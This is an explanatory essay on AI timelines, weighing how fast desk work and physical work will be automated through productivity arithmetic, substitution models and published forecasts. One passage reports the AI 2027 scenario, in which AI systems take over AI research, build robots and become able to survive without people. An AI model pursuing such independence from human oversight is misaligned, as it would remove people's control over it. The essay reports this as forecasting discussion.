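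By April 2026, programming agents had improved faster than some of the people with the earliest forecasts had expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed to tests of longer tasks and to the sales of Anthropic's programming agent, which reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after release. Businesses were evidently paying for help with real projects, which are messier than tests.

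Three months earlier, opinion had been moving the other way. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Malcolm Murray, who works on managing AI risks, says that many people pushed their forecasts back during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He expects "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay any complete change in society.

Employment figures are harder to interpret. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early studies. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in 2025 that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Another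 study found that wages in the most exposed sectors had not fallen. Jobs can also disappear because of interest rates or hold steady because managers are slow to reorganise, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI can do.

This evidence suggests that housework is hard to automate partly for reasons that apply to all messy work and partly because of problems specific to home robots. Messy office work should still be easier to automate, because AI can learn much of it from documents and its failures do less damage. Forecasters estimating when AI will manage all desk work should give more weight to tests like the *Remote Labor Index*, repeated with current models, than to how well robots do household tasks such as folding towels.

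### How much would desk work alone change?

Even if general AI arrived while people still did all the physical work, that work could limit its economic effects. Suppose that producing something takes 100 hours, of which 40 are physical and 60 are at a desk, and that AI makes the desk work *s* times faster. The job now takes 40 + 60/*s* hours, so the same total hours of labour produce

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/*s*)

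times as much as before. If *s* is 2, output rises by a factor of 1.43. If *s* is 10, it rises by 2.17. If the desk work takes no time at all, output rises by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and no further improvement in AI can raise it more. Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

The 40% is a round number for illustration. With a physical share of 20%, the limit would be 5, and with 60% it would be about 1.7.

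The limit of 2.5 also depends on whether the people who used to do the desk work move into physical work. If AI took over the quotes, invoices and orders that fill 60% of a plumber's week, she could spend the whole week on pipes and mend 2.5 times as many. For the whole economy to reach the limit, accountants and lawyers would have to become builders, cooks and carers. If none of them did, there would still be only 40 hours of physical work, and production would not increase under this model.

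One objection is that desk work can replace physical work. An engineer with more time can design a bridge that needs less steel, and a doctor on a video call can save a patient a journey. Customers can also switch to things that need little physical work, such as watching a film at home instead of going to the theatre. Economists often describe this kind of flexibility with a formula such as

output = (desk work)^0.6 × (physical work)^0.4.

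A hundredfold increase in desk work then raises output nearly 16-fold with no extra physical work, and output has no upper limit. The fixed recipe and this flexible one give very different answers, so the result depends mostly on how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which nobody has measured for changes this large.

Replacement probably gets harder as it goes on. Better design can reduce the number of bricks in a house, but not to zero, and a recipe can't replace food. As desk work becomes cheap, people also spend a growing share of their money on work that still has to be done by hand. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that services such as live music become relatively expensive because their productivity rises more slowly than that of other work. Karger and colleagues cite a study's forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points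 a year to productivity growth, along with its caveat that slow sectors may limit the total.

Another objection is that AI could make physical work more productive without robots. People already have the hands, eyes and sense of touch that robot makers are struggling to build, but many lack the skill for the work. An AI system could supply that skill through a headset, for example by looking at a fuse box and explaining which wire to disconnect. An office worker could then do some of an electrician's work without years of training. If AI guidance doubled what each hour of physical work produced, the limit in the example would rise from 2.5 to 5.

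How far this could go depends on the job. Good advice could save a mechanic most of a morning if the hard part is finding the fault. It would save a nurse very little time when turning a patient in bed, because the time goes into the movement. Some physical work, such as electrical work, is also dangerous when done by someone who only follows instructions.

Economists do not expect explosive growth even if capable robots arrive along with advanced AI. Karger and colleagues asked five groups, including economists and AI company staff, to consider a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. In that scenario, the economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% in the median forecast when no scenario was specified. At the higher rate, an economy doubles in about 20 years instead of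 28.

The survey can't show what respondents think would happen if AI advanced quickly at desk work but robots did not, because none of its scenarios describes that combination. In the "slow" scenario, software does half of all one-day freelance programming jobs and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. In the "moderate" scenario, robots do the dishes as fast as people. Karger and colleagues told respondents that some abilities might advance faster than others, but still asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall.

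### How soon would robots follow?

If general AI is defined to include physical work, its date depends on how long robots take to catch up once machines can do desk work. Estimates of that lag differ by decades, even among people who agree closely about software.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, argues that the delay would be short. In an early stage, it suggests, AI systems could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. In the simple model above, a tenfold rise would require all the office workers to move to physical jobs and everyone to become four times as productive under AI direction. In the next stage, robots do the physical work in factories that build more robots. Forethought estimates that this whole system could copy itself about once a year with roughly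 today's physical technology.

Even if the number of humanoid robots doubles every year, the time needed to reach a billion depends heavily on the starting number. Companies deployed roughly 15,000 in 2025, and going from there to a billion takes 16 doublings, or 16 years. But if manufacturers first converted a tenth of the world's annual production of about 90 million cars, making one robot in place of each car, they would have 9 million robots after a year of full production. Seven more doublings would bring the total past a billion.

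The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes an even faster sequence, in which AI systems take over AI research and then help convert car factories to make robots. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by 2030 these systems could have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. The group treats this as one possible course of events, and its forecasts have moved both later and earlier. HotNews.ro reports that at the start of 2026 the group expected superintelligence in 2034, and in April it moved its dates closer again.

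They came closer still in November, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says the AI Futures Project is more confident. Careful writers distinguish automating AI research from doing every digital task. Neither milestone requires a robot, so someone could forecast either for 2027 and still not expect a robot maid until 2040.

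All of these fast timetables assume that robotics mainly lacks intelligence. If so, a million automated researchers could quickly find better robot policies, simulators and hands. The RoboColosseum results are some evidence for this assumption, because two general-purpose models did better on average than models trained specifically to control robots.

The timetables also assume that robots can do nearly everything involved in making robots, including mining, building factories and repairing machines. If people still do a tenth of that work, output per hour of human work can rise at most tenfold, by the same arithmetic as before. Current factory robots are far from that capable. Epoch AI describes them as narrow and gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

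Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened to get large gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of total working hours.

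Their timetable rests on the assumption that existing people and organisations will set the pace. A supporter of Forethought's view could reply that automated companies might build new factories without having to persuade anyone at an old one to change. They would still need land, permits, electricity and customers, but getting these may take less than 40 years, especially if governments are competing with each other.

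Brooks expects a long delay for more physical reasons, such as the lack of good robot hands and touch data. More intelligence would help design a robot finger, but somebody still has to make the finger and test whether it wears out.

Much of this dispute therefore depends on how much of the time in robotics research goes to building and testing hardware. Suppose a reliable home robot needs ten more years of research at the current pace. If eight of those years are for thinking and programming, and AI reduces them to almost nothing, the robot will take about two years. If eight are for building hardware and testing it in homes, it will take at least eight. Developers can shorten some tests, such as measuring how often a rare accident happens, by running a thousand robots at once. That doesn't work as well for learning how a robot's finger ages, though engineers can speed up some kinds of wear.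 Nobody has published a good estimate of how research time divides between programming and physical work.

The effect on a forecast of general AI can be large. Take two forecasters who both give a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all desk work by 2035. One expects robots to follow almost at once, and gives a 90% chance that they will be able to do all physical work by 2035 if the desk work is automated by then. The other gives a 20% chance. If neither expects robots to master physical work before AI masters desk work, their chances of general AI by 2035, with physical work included, are

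0.6 × 0.9 = 54% and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

The first forecaster's median for general AI is before 2035, while the second's is well after it, although they agree completely about software.
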